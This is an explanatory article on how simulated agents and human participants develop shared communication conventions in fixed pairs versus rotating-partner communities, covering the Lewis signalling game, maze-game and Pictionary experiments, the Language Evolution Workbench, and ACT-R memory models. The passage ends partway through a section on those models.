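# How simulated agents form shared communication conventions in fixed pairs and in communities with changing partners

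## Conventions, fixed pairs and rotating partners

A communication convention is a link between a form and a meaning that a group shares but that could just as well have been different. English speakers say "dog", French speakers say "chien", and neither word resembles the animal. Since the 1990s, researchers have built computer simulations in which artificial agents start without conventions and develop them by exchanging messages. The agents range from simple rule-followers to neural networks and language models, and the forms they send can be words, symbols or drawings.

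The conventions that agents form depend a good deal on who talks to whom. In fixed pairs, each agent talks to the same partner throughout. With rotating partners, the agents of one community form new pairs from time to time. The re-pairing interval is the number of exchanges two agents have before they change partners. It can be as short as one exchange, and in fixed pairs it never ends.

### Lewis's signalling game

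The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in 1969. He started from coordination problems, situations in which people benefit only if their choices fit together. *Saying what you mean in dialogue* (Garrod and Anderson, 1987) illustrates the idea with a telephone line that fails mid-conversation. One person should call back while the other waits. It doesn't matter who calls, but if both call or both wait, neither gets through.

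Lewis's signalling game applies this to meaning. A speaker sees which of two states of the world holds, say rain or sun, and sends one of two signals, "ba" or "ku". The hearer, who knows only the signal, takes either an umbrella or a hat. Both players gain if the hearer's choice fits the weather, and neither gains otherwise.

The speaker has four possible rules (always say "ba", always say "ku", or use a different word for rain and sun, in either of two ways), and the hearer also has four. Exactly two of the sixteen combinations succeed every time. In one, "ba" goes with rain and "ku" with sun, and in the other the words are swapped. Nothing in the game favours either. With *n* meanings and *n* forms, there are *n*! equally good codes, or 6 for three meanings and 3,628,800 for ten.

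Once two players use one of the perfect codes, neither can do better by changing alone, so the convention is stable. A bad code can be stable for the same reason. If rain and sun are equally common, a speaker who always says "ba" and a hearer who always takes the umbrella succeed half the time, and neither can improve on that alone. So the fact that a code has stopped changing doesn't show that it works.

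Lewis explained a community's shared code by precedent and common knowledge. People repeat what worked before, everyone knows the practice, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Barr (2004), in *Establishing conventional communication systems*, doubts that speakers need common knowledge. Barr cites experiments in which listeners considered objects that the speaker plainly did not know about, which they would not be expected to do if they relied on mutual knowledge. In many simulations, too, an agent has no picture of the community, only a list of form-meaning links that it revises after each success or failure.

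### What researchers measure

A mapping is one stored link between a form and a meaning, and an agent's lexicon is the set of all mappings in its memory. Lexicon size is the number of mappings, though some studies count distinct forms instead, which can give a very different figure. Synonymy means several forms for one meaning, and homonymy means several meanings for one form.

Understanding is how much of the speaker's meaning the hearer recovers. When the hearer picks one meaning from a list, researchers can measure understanding by accuracy, the share of exchanges in which the hearer picks correctly. When a message has several parts, the hearer can be partly right, so researchers use precision, recall and the F1 score, which combines them. Precision is the share of the hearer's interpretation that the speaker meant, and recall is the share of the speaker's meaning that the hearer recovered.

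Suppose the speaker means that a fox chased a hen across a yard. That is four elements: chasing, fox, hen and yard. The hearer takes the message to mean that a fox ate a hen, which is three elements, two of them right. Precision is 2/3, or 0.67, and recall is 2/4, or 0.50. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.67 × 0.50 / (0.67 + 0.50) = 0.57

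The harmonic mean of precision and recall is low if either one is low. A hearer that guessed every possible element would have perfect recall but very low precision, so it would score badly.

Conventionality is the probability that two agents, picked at random, use the same form for the same thing in the same situation. In a community of eight where five agents say "ba" for rain and three say "ku", there are 28 possible pairs. Ten of them agree on "ba" and three on "ku", so conventionality is 13/28, or 0.46. The agents could still understand each other perfectly if they all know both words and neither word means anything else.

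Reliability is how dependably forms convey the intended meaning over time and across partners. The most direct check is a stranger test, which measures communication success between agents that have never interacted. Role alternation, the rule that each agent sometimes speaks and sometimes listens, also matters because an agent that only speaks cannot learn other agents' forms.

### Two pairs with opposite codes

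In an example with four agents, agents 1 and 2 have settled on "ba" for rain and "ku" for sun, while agents 3 and 4 have settled on the reverse. Every lexicon holds two mappings, and success within each pair is 100%. If agent 1 is then paired with agent 3, they misunderstand every message. When agent 1 sends "ba" for rain, for instance, agent 3 takes it to mean sun. Their success rate is 0%, worse than the 50% expected from blind guessing.

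The agents now stay in the new pairs, 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Each agent both speaks and listens, and after each exchange the hearer finds out what the speaker meant. The resulting lexicons depend on what the agents do with their old mappings.

If the agents keep every mapping, each lexicon grows to four: "ba" for rain, "ba" for sun, "ku" for rain and "ku" for sun. There are still only two forms, but each meaning now has both forms (synonymy) and each form has both meanings (homonymy). An agent that picks among its mappings at random succeeds half the time with any partner. Agents 1 and 2, which had a perfect code before they met other agents, therefore now succeed only half the time with each other.

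If each hearer instead drops an old mapping when a new one contradicts it, the order of speaking determines whether the community ends up with one code. Suppose agents 1 and 2 speak first, once about each meaning. Agents 3 and 4 adopt their code, and all four agree. But if agents 1 and 4 speak first, agent 3 adopts agent 1's code and agent 2 adopts agent 4's. Both new pairs then communicate perfectly, but the community is still evenly split between two codes, and former partners now use different ones. Agents 1 and 4 have never met, so pairing them tests how well strangers communicate. They succeed 100% of the time in the first case and 0% in the second.

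If hearers get no feedback, agent 3 hears "ba", takes it to mean sun, and stores the mapping it already had, so it has no record of the mistake.

| What happens | Mappings per agent | Success with old partner | Success with new partner | Conventionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mixing | 2 | 100% | 0% | 1/3 |
| Hearers keep every mapping and choose at random | 4 | 50% | 50% | 1/2 |
| Hearers replace mappings; agents 1 and 2 speak first | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
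| Hearers replace mappings; agents 1 and 4 speak first | 2 | 100% lost, now 0% | 100% | 1/3 |
| No feedback | 2 | 100% | 0% | 1/3 |

### The maze game

Several of the simulations copy experiments with people. The oldest of these experiments is Garrod and Anderson's maze game, which was later the model for the Language Evolution Workbench, a simulation with ten agents. Two players sat in separate rooms, each at a screen showing a maze of boxes connected by paths. Players saw their own position and goal but not their partner's. Gates blocked some of the paths, and a player's gates changed only when the partner stepped on a switch that the partner could not see. The two therefore had to keep telling each other where they were.

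Twenty-nine pairs of Glasgow undergraduates played 56 games and produced 1,396 descriptions of locations. Garrod and Anderson sorted these into four types:

- Path descriptions (36.8%) took the listener on a route, such as two along and two up from a corner.
- Co-ordinate descriptions (23.4%) gave a grid reference such as "C 4".
- Line descriptions (22.5%) named a row or column and then a place on it.
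- Figural descriptions (17.3%) relied on a shape in the maze, such as a rectangle or a limb sticking out.

Twenty pairs played at least two games that could be compared. Both players had the same favourite type in 10 of the 20 pairs in the first game and in 19 in the second. Two speakers drawn at random from the pool would share a favourite 28% of the time in the first game and 29% in the second. Because this chance rate barely changed, the agreement formed within the pairs and not through all the speakers drifting to the same type.

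Different pairs also ended up with different, sometimes opposite, conventions. One pair used "row" only for vertical lines of boxes, while another used it only for horizontal lines. This is the same problem as with "ba" and "ku", but it arose with English words among people who already shared the language.

Players rarely reached a shared scheme by discussing terms. Garrod and Anderson found explicit negotiation in only 15 games, usually late, and the agreed scheme predicted just 59% of the players' later descriptions in that game. They propose that players instead follow a rule called output/input co-ordination, in which each player forms a description using the same scheme needed to understand their partner's last one. The rule requires players to alternate between speaking and listening, since a player who never listened would have no description to match.

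It also has the weakness that the centre of a five-by-five grid is "C 3" whichever corner the players count from. Two players can therefore understand each other about the centre while using different schemes, and discover the difference only when one of them moves.

### From pairs to a community

Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, extended the maze game from pairs to groups. Healey (1997), in *Expertise or Expert-ese?*, explains the comparison most relevant here, between two groups in which every game paired people who had not played each other before. Players in the community group drew all their partners from one small pool, so two people meeting for the first time might both have played the same third person. In the control group, partners came from a much larger pool, and the experimenters arranged the pairings so that no such shared history could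 build up.

The community group converged quickly and strongly on one type of description, and the control group did not. It converged when the average player had met fewer than half of the community's members. Barr notes that nobody had told the players that their partners came from a single community. Their convergence without being told seems to count against Lewis's requirement of common knowledge, but it is not decisive, because they may have guessed from how alike their partners sounded.

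Healey saw that another explanation was possible. There might be one best way to describe a maze to many different people, and each member of the community might have found it independently. The description scheme would then be expertise in the task rather than a convention, and it should work just as well with an outsider. To test this, Healey divided 48 people into groups of eight and had them play five rounds of a paper version of the maze task, each time with a new partner from their own group. In the sixth round, half of the pairs again came from one group, and the other half mixed people from different groups. Partners in both halves had not played together before, so the only difference was whether they shared a community.

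Across the rounds, errors fell from about 30% to 20%, and the number of items a pair finished in two minutes rose from 2.4 to 8.1 in the sixth round. Mixed pairs did as well as the others on both counts, though with only twelve pairs of each kind, a modest disadvantage in accuracy could have gone undetected. The balance between figural descriptions of the maze and abstract ones (lines and grids) differed reliably between the two kinds of pair, and in the mixed pairs it was statistically indistinguishable from that of complete beginners. People who met someone from another group seem to have given up their group's way of talking and fallen back on descriptions that anyone could follow. Success with a stranger therefore doesn't prove that a convention carried over, because people can also succeed by abandoning it, which the four agents above had no means of doing.

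### The Pictionary study

In 2010, Fay, Garrod, Roberts and Swoboda compared fixed pairs with rotating partners, using drawings in place of speech. Reitter and Lebiere describe the design in *Towards Explaining the Evolution of Domain Languages with Cognitive Simulation* and copied it for simulated players with human-like memory. In the original experiment, one participant drew a concept on a shared screen and the other guessed which it was. The list had 16 concepts to draw and 4 decoys, and many were easy to confuse, such as theatre, drama and soap opera. Participants took turns drawing and guessing. They could not speak or use letters or numbers, and they never learned whether a guess was right.

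Each person played 42 games. Thirty-two people were in sixteen fixed pairs and played every game with the same partner. Another 32 were in four communities of eight and changed partners after every six games, so each person played with all seven other members of their community.

Accuracy started at around 70% and levelled off at around 95% in both arrangements. In the communities, it dropped when members first changed partners and took a few rounds to recover, while the fixed pairs had no such drop. We would expect a drop from the example with "ba" and "ku", but accuracy stayed far above 0%. Early drawings still look like what they stand for, so a new partner who has never seen your sign for a museum can often work it out.

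By the last round, the members of each community had largely agreed on their signs. Tamariz, Ellison and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural selection drives the evolution of human communication systems*, reanalysed these drawings and counted the kinds of sign each community used for each concept. The average was 4.19 in the first round, about one for each of the four pairs then playing, and fell steadily to 1.64 in the seventh. Different communities settled on different signs, so there was no single best drawing that everyone would have found independently. Richie, Hall and colleagues, in *Converging evidence*, add that outside raters in the 2010 study judged the final drawings within a community more alike than those of isolated pairs.

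To explain why one sign won out, Tamariz and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the 64 histories (four communities, 16 concepts each). In the best fit, people mostly kept their own sign until they met a better one, then switched. This fits poorly with output/input co-ordination, under which people match their partner's sign whatever it is like. However, a sign counts as "better" in the model because of how it spread, so the explanation is somewhat circular, and random copying fits 28% of the histories equally well.

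### What outsiders make of the drawings

Fay and Ellison (2013), in *The Cultural Evolution of Human Communication Systems in Different Sized Populations*, provide some independent evidence on quality. They showed the 2010 drawings to students who had not helped make them, and analysed the answers of 78. Each student saw either early or late drawings, half from fixed pairs and half from communities, and guessed the concepts from the list of twenty. Students did better on late drawings from communities than on late drawings from fixed pairs, but the source made no difference for early drawings. They also learned the late community drawings faster, needing an average of 3.88 attempts to get one right three times in a row, compared with 4.34 for late drawings from fixed pairs.

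The early drawings were the easiest for outsiders to read, taking about 3.5 attempts whether they came from fixed pairs or communities. Signs became harder for outsiders to read under both arrangements, but less so when partners rotated. In one fixed pair, the drawing for "theatre" shrank from a stage with curtains, actors and an audience to a line and two circles. One community's sign for "museum" became a bone, which still hints at a dinosaur skeleton.

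Fay and Ellison credit the community's larger pool of competing signs, from which people could pick those that were both simple and recognisable. Richie and colleagues object that the two arrangements differed mainly in group size, eight against two. The number of games per partner also differed. A fixed pair had 42 games to simplify its drawings into private shorthand, while a community pair had six before changing partners. Reitter and Lebiere suggest that a change of partner partly resets this process, and that communities might end up with equally private signs if each of their pairs played as many games as a fixed pair.

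A later drawing experiment, *Style of pictorial representation is shaped by intergroup contact*, compared groups of three with groups of nine and did not find the advantage of larger groups. Drawings became simplified and opaque to outsiders in both. Even in a group of three, people change partners, so the important step could still be the one from a single partner to two.

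## The Language Evolution Workbench: ten agents in fixed or changing pairs

In the drawing experiments, a new partner could often guess a sign's meaning from what it looked like. Agents that exchange abstract symbols can't do this, so a change of partner could disrupt their communication more. *Establishing linguistic conventions in task-oriented primeval dialogue* (Bachwerk and Vogel, 2012) compared fixed pairs with rotating partners in simulations with ten agents. The agents worked the same way in both arrangements.

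The comparison uses the Language Evolution Workbench, which Vogel and Woods (2006) introduced in *A platform for simulating language evolution*. Their platform lets experimenters set the number of agents, how often they try to communicate, how much they hold in short-term memory and other features. By the time of the comparison, it had more than 20 settings. The agents begin with no words, but they can notice an event, attend to the same event as a partner and string symbols together. A hearer assumes that an utterance has something to do with the event. Bachwerk and Vogel wanted to simulate the first users of language more closely than laboratory experiments can, since modern volunteers already know what a word is.

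### One exchange

A companion paper on group structure, Bachwerk and Vogel (2012), in *Modelling Social Structures and Hierarchies in Language Evolution*, gives the details of an exchange. The sample event there is "xcvww human twedf inanimate", in which the two nonsense labels stand for types of event. One event can contain another, so we can read the sample as "see, person, fall, stone": a person sees a stone fall. The exchange then goes like this:

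1. The program picks a speaker and a hearer and shows both of them the event.
2. The speaker divides the event into chunks, for instance [see] [person] [fall, stone].
3. For each chunk, the speaker uses a word from its lexicon. If it has none, it invents one by picking a syllable at random. Suppose it picks "ba", "ku" and "mi". It sends "bakumi", with no gaps.
4. The hearer divides the event in its own way, say [see, person, fall] [stone]. It also has to cut up the utterance without knowing the word boundaries, and might arrive at "baku" and "mi".
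5. The hearer looks up each piece in its lexicon. If it finds nothing, it assumes that the piece means some part of the event as it has divided it.
6. The agents store the links between forms and meanings that they have just used.

The speaker now has "mi" for a falling stone, and the hearer may have "mi" for a stone, in which case they share the form but not the mapping. The hearer may also have stored "baku" as one word, which it can use when it speaks. Agents invent only one-syllable words, so longer ones enter the lexicons when hearers split utterances incorrectly, as here.

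Each mapping has a weight that increases every time the agent experiences that mapping. In the group-structure study, the weights also decayed over time, and speakers chose among competing words by frequency.

In the workbench, the hearer isn't told what the speaker meant and has to work it out from the utterance and the event. Bachwerk (2013), in *Effects of social structure on establishing lexical conventions in a computational model*, criticises other simulations for assuming "telepathic communication", an assumption with little support from neighbouring fields. Because both agents see the event, even a hearer with an empty lexicon can guess part of the message correctly, so some of the understanding that the program measures comes from lucky guesses.

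### Remembering only successful exchanges

Bachwerk and Vogel mainly wanted to know what happens if agents remember only the exchanges that worked. Two settings control this. The minimum success threshold is the least information a hearer must recover for an exchange to count as a success. The probability that success matters, which we can call *p*, is the chance that agents discard an exchange that falls below the threshold. At *p* = 0 they remember everything, including every wrong guess, and at *p* = 1 they remember only successful exchanges.

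The outcome of a shared task is meant to show roughly whether a message got through. If two hunters bring down their prey, they must have understood each other well enough. This feedback is much weaker than in the example with "ba" and "ku", where the hearer found out exactly what the speaker meant. Here the agents keep or drop the exchange as a whole, so an exchange that passes a low threshold can add several wrong mappings to memory along with a right one.

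Bachwerk and Vogel tried five values of *p* (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and four thresholds (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1). The threshold makes no difference when *p* is 0, so *p* = 0 gives one setting and each of the other four values gives four. With two arrangements of partners, the total is 2 × (1 + 4 × 4) = 34 settings. They ran each setting 600 times, for 20,400 runs in all.

In the rotating arrangement, the agents changed partners every 100 epochs. Each epoch consisted of ten exchanges among the ten agents, so there were 1,000 exchanges between changes. Each of the five pairs therefore had about 200 exchanges before changing partners, with each agent speaking in roughly half of them. This is far more than the six games per partner in the Pictionary study.

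Bachwerk and Vogel do not give the total length of a run. The group-structure study ran for 200 rounds of ten exchanges, and a later study with the same program ran for 500. If the runs here were of similar length, an agent would have had only two partners in 200 rounds, or five in 500, out of nine possible partners. The "community" may therefore have been closer to a series of long partnerships than to a group in which everyone talks to everyone.

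### Larger lexicons and lower understanding

Agents with rotating partners had larger lexicons than agents in fixed pairs (t = 35.52) but understood each other less well, as measured by the F1 score (t = −15.85). On average, more agents also knew each of their mappings. A t value is the size of a difference relative to how much it would be expected to vary by chance, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as statistically significant.

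Bachwerk and Vogel measured several other properties of the lexicons. Lexicon use is the share of the forms in an utterance that the hearer finds in its lexicon. Lexicon precision is the share of correct meanings among those the hearer took from its lexicon, so it excludes pure guesses. Their graphs show these measures for both arrangements, but their tests cover only the effect of *p*.

| Measure | Rotating partners compared with fixed pairs | Effect of success mattering more |
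|---|---|---|
| Understanding (F1) | Lower (t = −15.85) | Higher (t = 26.68 to 210.63) |
| Lexicon size | Larger (t = 35.52) | Smaller (t = −40.06 to −75.26) |
| Distinct forms | No test given | Fewer (t = −39.81 to −78.23) |
| Lexicon use | No test given | Lower (t = −4.57 to −20.38) |
| Lexicon precision | No test given | Higher (t = 11.63 to 101.64) |
| Synonymy | No test given | No clear change at *p* = 0.25, lower above that (t = −4.64 to −28.18) |
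| Homonymy | No test given | Less affected than lexicon size, no test given |
| Agents who know a mapping | More | More |

Agents that forget their failures end up with smaller lexicons. They recognize less of what they hear, but they interpret what they recognize correctly more often. Synonymy and homonymy change less than lexicon size does. Bachwerk and Vogel attribute this to the agents losing distinct meanings about as fast as distinct forms, which keeps the ratio between the two roughly the same.

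### The size of the differences

The t values are large, but they depend heavily on the number of runs. White, Rassweiler and colleagues point out in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results* that a modeller can reach almost any level of significance by running the program for longer. They also argue that testing whether the results differ is useless, because changing the program surely changes them somehow, and we want to know by how much. In one of their examples, a simulated reef, the lobsters' feeding rule had a highly significant effect, but the modellers who built the reef concluded from the output that the rule made little difference.

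Bachwerk and Vogel do not state the average scores behind their t values, but a rough size can be worked out. If each test compared all 10,200 runs of one arrangement with all 10,200 of the other, the difference in standard deviations is

t × √(2 / 10,200)

This gives differences of about 0.22 standard deviations for understanding and 0.50 for lexicon size. If scores follow a bell curve and we pick one run of each arrangement at random, with the other settings equal, the run with rotating partners would have the larger lexicon about 64% of the time and better understanding about 44% of the time. With 6 runs per setting instead of 600, the same difference in understanding would give a t of about −1.6, which would not be statistically significant.

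So rotating partners seems to have a real but modest disadvantage. What the agents remember matters more. At the highest values of *p*, the t values for lexicon precision are several times as large as the t value for the effect of the pairing arrangement on understanding, even though they must come from fewer runs.

### Exchanges left out of the score

As Bachwerk and Vogel note, the effect of *p* on understanding is harder to interpret, because the understanding score leaves out failed exchanges whenever success matters. A made-up example shows how much this omission can change the score. Suppose that the agents never learn anything, so that a fifth of exchanges always reach the threshold, with an average score of 0.80, and the rest always average 0.10.

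| *p* | Exchanges remembered and counted | Successes among them | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 0.24 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 25% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 33% | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 0.80 |

The average more than triples without any improvement in communication. Some of the rise that Bachwerk and Vogel found must come from this, and the t value of 210.63 does not show how much. Lexicon precision is better evidence that the agents' words improved, though Bachwerk and Vogel do not say whether it includes the discarded exchanges.

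Bachwerk and Vogel leave out the threshold's effects, partly because they were not significant. That lack of significance is also puzzling, because at *p* = 1 and a threshold of 1, only perfect exchanges count. If the program scores success in the same way as understanding, the average at those settings would have to be exactly 1. It should be lower at a threshold of 0.25, unless nearly every successful exchange was perfect. Perhaps the program scores success and understanding differently.

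The score leaves out failures under both arrangements by the same rule, so this omission cannot explain why rotating partners did worse. It probably makes the gap look smaller than it is, because if agents fail more often just after a change of partner, the score omits many of those failures. The cleanest comparison would use only the runs with *p* = 0, where every exchange counts, but Bachwerk and Vogel do not report it separately.

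### No test with strangers

Agents in fixed pairs talked only to their own partner, so their understanding score measures how well two agents with a long shared history understand each other. With rotating partners, the score also covers the period after each change, when the two agents may never have spoken before, so the fixed pairs had the easier test.

A fairer test would have agents from different fixed pairs talk to each other. They would probably do badly because they would share almost no mappings, although the event in front of them would still allow some lucky guesses. Bachwerk and Vogel conclude that rotating partners brings no advantage for a "reliable means of communication". Their results support this for conversation with the current partner, but do not cover reliability with the next partner, where we would expect rotation to help.

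The wider spread of mappings under rotation also follows partly from the setup. In fixed pairs, a mapping cannot spread beyond two agents, so a third agent can know it only if another pair happens to invent the same word for the same thing. With 41 syllables to choose from, as in the group-structure study, that would happen about once in 41 attempts if all syllables are equally likely. The average number of agents who know a mapping therefore stays between one and roughly two in fixed pairs, while with rotating partners it could in principle reach ten.

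The result is still informative, because rotation does not guarantee any spread. Each agent could have kept adding private misunderstandings that nobody else had. But Bachwerk and Vogel do not show how far the mappings travelled under rotation alone. They break the shared vocabulary down by the number of agents who know each mapping, but only for different values of *p*, without separating the arrangements. They summarise the pattern with a formula:

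share of mappings = *a*^*p* × *b*^(−*n*)

Here *n* is the number of agents who know the mapping, and *a* and *b* are constants whose values the paper does not give. If *b* were 2, for example, each additional agent would halve the share, and mappings known to all ten agents would be 256 times rarer than mappings known to two. This formula describes a community in which many words are known to only a few agents and very few words are widely shared.

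The printed t values for this measure may also be swapped. Bachwerk and Vogel give a range for the effect of the arrangement (3.58 to 91.14) and a single value for the effect of success mattering (86.64), but for their other measures they give the range for success mattering. Both effects are positive either way.

### Why rotating partners did worse

More agents can know a mapping even as they understand each other less. Two agents may both know a word for "stone" and still misunderstand each other because the speaker picks another word, or because the hearer also links the same word to something else. This happened to the four agents with "ba" and "ku" when they kept every old mapping.

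Something similar probably happens here. After about 200 exchanges, an agent's mappings from its first partner carry considerable weight. If it chooses words by frequency, it will keep using those words with its second partner until newer ones carry as much weight. It also stores the second partner's words, so its lexicon grows and more of its forms have competing meanings.

Bachwerk and Vogel blame the agents' limited abilities. One limitation they cite is that the agents cannot negotiate which convention to use. This explanation is not very convincing, since the human players in the maze game rarely negotiated either.

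Their other explanation is better. Speaking and listening are separate in the workbench, and agents don't change how they use a mapping based on whether it worked. An agent that hears a new word adds it to a list, where an older word may outweigh it. Agents alternate between speaking and listening, but they don't usually match their partner's last description, as the maze players do. Storing only successful exchanges keeps some bad mappings out of memory, but it doesn't lower the weight of a mapping that worked with the old partner and fails with the new one.

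### Closed groups and best friends

The group-structure study provides more evidence on the effect of meeting fewer partners. Nine agents formed three groups of three, and Bachwerk and Vogel varied how often a speaker chose a hearer from its own group, from never to always. Understanding rose with every increase in isolation (t of at least 14.10). Lexicons shrank only once at least 80% of exchanges stayed inside the group, and synonymy fell only when the groups were completely closed. These results fit the comparison of fixed and rotating pairs, and they include a test of one measure for which that comparison has none.

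Homonymy rose with isolation because agents in this study could choose themselves as hearers, as a crude model of thinking. An agent talking to itself did not remember, as a hearer, what it had just meant as a speaker, so it could give a new word two meanings in a single exchange. If speakers chose evenly within their group, agents were talking to themselves in a third of all exchanges in the closed groups, compared with a ninth when the agents mixed freely. Self-talk also complicates the result for understanding, because an agent talking to itself shares a lexicon with its hearer.

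In half of the settings, one agent belonged to no group and served as a link between them. The others addressed it 20% of the time. Understanding was lower with this agent than without it (t = −12.43), so a connection between groups is not enough by itself for a convention to spread. The linking agent built up a very large lexicon from the different groups, but it spoke no more often than anyone else, so it took in far more than it passed on.

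Bachwerk and Vogel suggest that the more sociable agents, with their larger lexicons, would understand a wider range of speakers, including those with other dialects. They infer this from the lexicons. This study, too, did not test how well agents understood strangers, since the closed groups never spoke to outsiders.

Bachwerk and Vogel's later study, *Language and Friendships*, added one of the abilities that the agents had lacked. After each exchange, agents changed the weight of every mapping they had used according to how well the exchange went. The change was the success score minus 0.25, so a mapping gained 0.35 after an exchange that scored 0.60 and lost 0.15 after one that scored 0.10. Agents could also update their preference for a partner in the same way, at one of three speeds or not at all, so that they talked more to those they understood.

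The results hardly differed between the four versions, except that the agents that changed their preferences fastest had somewhat higher understanding (t = 6.919) and less synonymy (t = −7.745) than the rest. More than half of them ended up with a "best friend", a partner they chose at least half the time, and Bachwerk and Vogel consider this the main reason for these agents' success. So concentrating on one partner still seems to help a little, even when agents learn which mappings work. The study had no version without such learning, so it can't show how much the learning helps agents with rotating partners.

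Bachwerk and Vogel found it hard to imagine how agents that mostly ignore the rest of the group could have agreed on a common language. They recommended that future simulations prevent the population from breaking up into exclusive pairs.

### Conventions without feedback

Bachwerk and Vogel conclude from the effect of *p* that experiencing some success is the "all important foundation" for conventions and for their spread through a community. Their results show that dropping failures helps in this program, but don't establish whether conventions need it.

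Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, rebuilt several competing models in one simple framework and found that similar mechanisms drove all of them. They propose three requirements: agents must create and pass on information about what signals refer to, something must counter ambiguity, and agents must lose some information. Success in communication is not itself a requirement. Dropping failed exchanges could meet the last two requirements, since ambiguous words fail more often and so enter memory less often, but other ways of forgetting might also meet them.

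Blythe and Fisch (2025), in *Exploiting individual differences to bootstrap communication*, go further and show that a large population can develop shared signals without feedback. They argue that explanations that depend on feedback are paradoxical, because two agents can confirm that the hearer understood only if they can already communicate the meaning in some other way, which makes the new signal redundant. They argue that treating survival as feedback doesn't avoid the problem, because the hearer learns of the failure from a predator's attack at least as clearly as from pointing. Bachwerk and Vogel could reply that a hunt shows whether the hunters understood each other but not which word meant what.

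In Blythe and Fisch's model, speaker and hearer have similar expectations about the topic before anyone speaks. The hearer interprets the signal, assumes that it has understood correctly and remembers the result. Small differences between agents then do the rest. Suppose one agent uses "ba" for rain 90% of the time and another uses it 50% of the time. Each moves towards the other, but not equally. Leaving out constant factors, the first moves by

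−0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.018

and the second by

0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.050

where 0.2 is each agent's distance from their average of 70%. The average therefore rises by 0.016, and the more common word gains ground. If both agents had started at 70%, nothing would have changed.

Feedback even has a disadvantage in this model. Agents that start from nothing reliably learn to communicate with feedback only if the number of meanings is below 1/(λα), where λ is the rate of forgetting and α is the strength of the agents' initial expectation that any signal may go with any meaning. With λ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the limit is 2,000 meanings. Above it, early attempts fail so often that lucky successes die out before they can spread. Without feedback there is no such limit, provided the speaker's and hearer's expectations are similar enough.

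This counts against the claim that success is necessary, but it doesn't show that the workbench's agents could have managed without it. Blythe and Fisch's result applies to large, well-connected populations and assumes that the hearer receives a recognisable signal. The workbench is a harder case because it has ten agents in long partnerships, and they divide both events and utterances differently.

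### Cooperative tasks and gossip

Because conventions did better when success mattered, Bachwerk and Vogel argue that human language is very unlikely to have emerged for an activity in which success doesn't matter, such as gossip. They think it probably arose when people had to cooperate to survive. They are arguing against the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's theory that language grew out of grooming and gossip.

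The simulation has a rule for forgetting failed exchanges, but it doesn't include hunting or gossip. The argument also depends on the assumption that gossipers don't care whether they understand each other. This seems wrong, because if you hear that a neighbour cheats and think of the wrong neighbour, you will trust the cheat and avoid an honest person.

Recent models of gossip support this objection. *Explaining the evolution of gossip* presents a simulation in which gossip spreads reputations, and people cooperate with gossipers to protect their own. Gossip sustains cooperation in this model, so the two are hardly alternatives. *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation* (2024), a University of Pennsylvania report on work by Mari Kawakatsu and colleagues, adds that people must gossip for longer to stabilise cooperation when the gossip contains more random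 errors, so accuracy matters in gossip too. However, these models describe how reputations spread and don't explain how gossipers first came to have words.

A weaker version of Bachwerk and Vogel's claim is more plausible, namely that a joint task gives people a better chance to connect a failure with the words that caused it. A failed hunt is obvious within hours, while a misunderstood rumour may cause trouble weeks later or never. But the workbench cannot test this version either, because its agents learn at once whether an exchange succeeded. The group-structure study also offers little support for the cooperative theory. Isolated groups did best in it, and Bachwerk and Vogel acknowledge that this is hard to reconcile with theories that trace language to cooperation within or between groups.

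## Simulated Pictionary players with human-like memory

The agents in the workbench probably did worse with changing partners because words from an old partner competed with words from the new one. Reitter and Lebiere built agents that let old mappings fade and check new ones for ambiguity. In 2009 they ran the Pictionary experiment with 64 of these agents. As in the human version, which had the same number of concepts and the same changes of partner, the agents got no feedback on whether a guess was right.

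### How the agents remember

The agents' memory comes from ACT-R, a theory of human thinking that the psychologist John Anderson developed. In ACT-R, every item in memory has an activation, a number that determines how easily a person can retrieve it. Reitter and Lebiere (2010), in *Did Social Networks Shape Language Evolution?*, give the formula:

activation = ln(*t*₁^(−*d*) + *t*₂^(−*d*) + …) + (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + …) + ε

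The first bracket covers past use. Each *t* is the time since one use of the item, and *d* is the decay rate, usually 0.5. At that rate, a use four times as old counts half as much. The second bracket covers cues, the other things on the person's mind. Each *S* is how strongly a cue is associated with the item, and each *w* is that cue's weight. Someone thinking of a parliament, for example, will retrieve "building" more easily. The last term, ε, is random noise. If the total falls below a threshold, retrieval fails.

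Because of decay, a new mapping can overtake an old one that the agent has used more often. Lebiere and Reitter, in *ACT-UP*, put one exchange at about a minute of simulated time, so in a game of 16 concepts each concept comes up roughly every 16 minutes. Suppose an agent has linked a concept to the same drawings in three games running, and its partner then switches to different drawings. If we measure time in games, the sums in the first bracket one game after the switch are:

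old mapping: 1/√2 + 1/√3 + 1/√4 = 1.78
new mapping: 1/√1 = 1.00

If the partner uses the new drawings again, the sums one game later are:

old mapping: 1/√3 + 1/√4 + 1/√5 = 1.52
new mapping: 1/√1 + 1/√2 = 1.71

With equally strong cues and the amount of noise that Reitter and Lebiere used, the agent would retrieve the new mapping about 12% of the time at first and about 59% of the time a game later. The old mapping stays in memory, but the agent retrieves it less and less often.

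The memory equations come from psychology, but the agents' strategies for drawing and guessing are Reitter and Lebiere's own. They first tried to write the whole model in standard ACT-R, with about 40 rules. They estimate in *Accountable Modeling in ACT-UP, a Scalable, Rapid-Prototyping ACT-R Implementation* that this took two months, and the results never came close to the human data. They then wrote ACT-UP, a toolbox that keeps ACT-R's memory but lets programmers write the rest as ordinary code, and had a working model in under two weeks. Thomson and Lebiere (2026) are still extending the toolbox in *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture*.

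### Common and individual knowledge

The agents must communicate concepts that they cannot draw directly, so they combine three drawings of concrete things. For "hospital", these might be a building, an ambulance and a syringe. The form is always a set of three drawings, and a mapping links this set to a concept.

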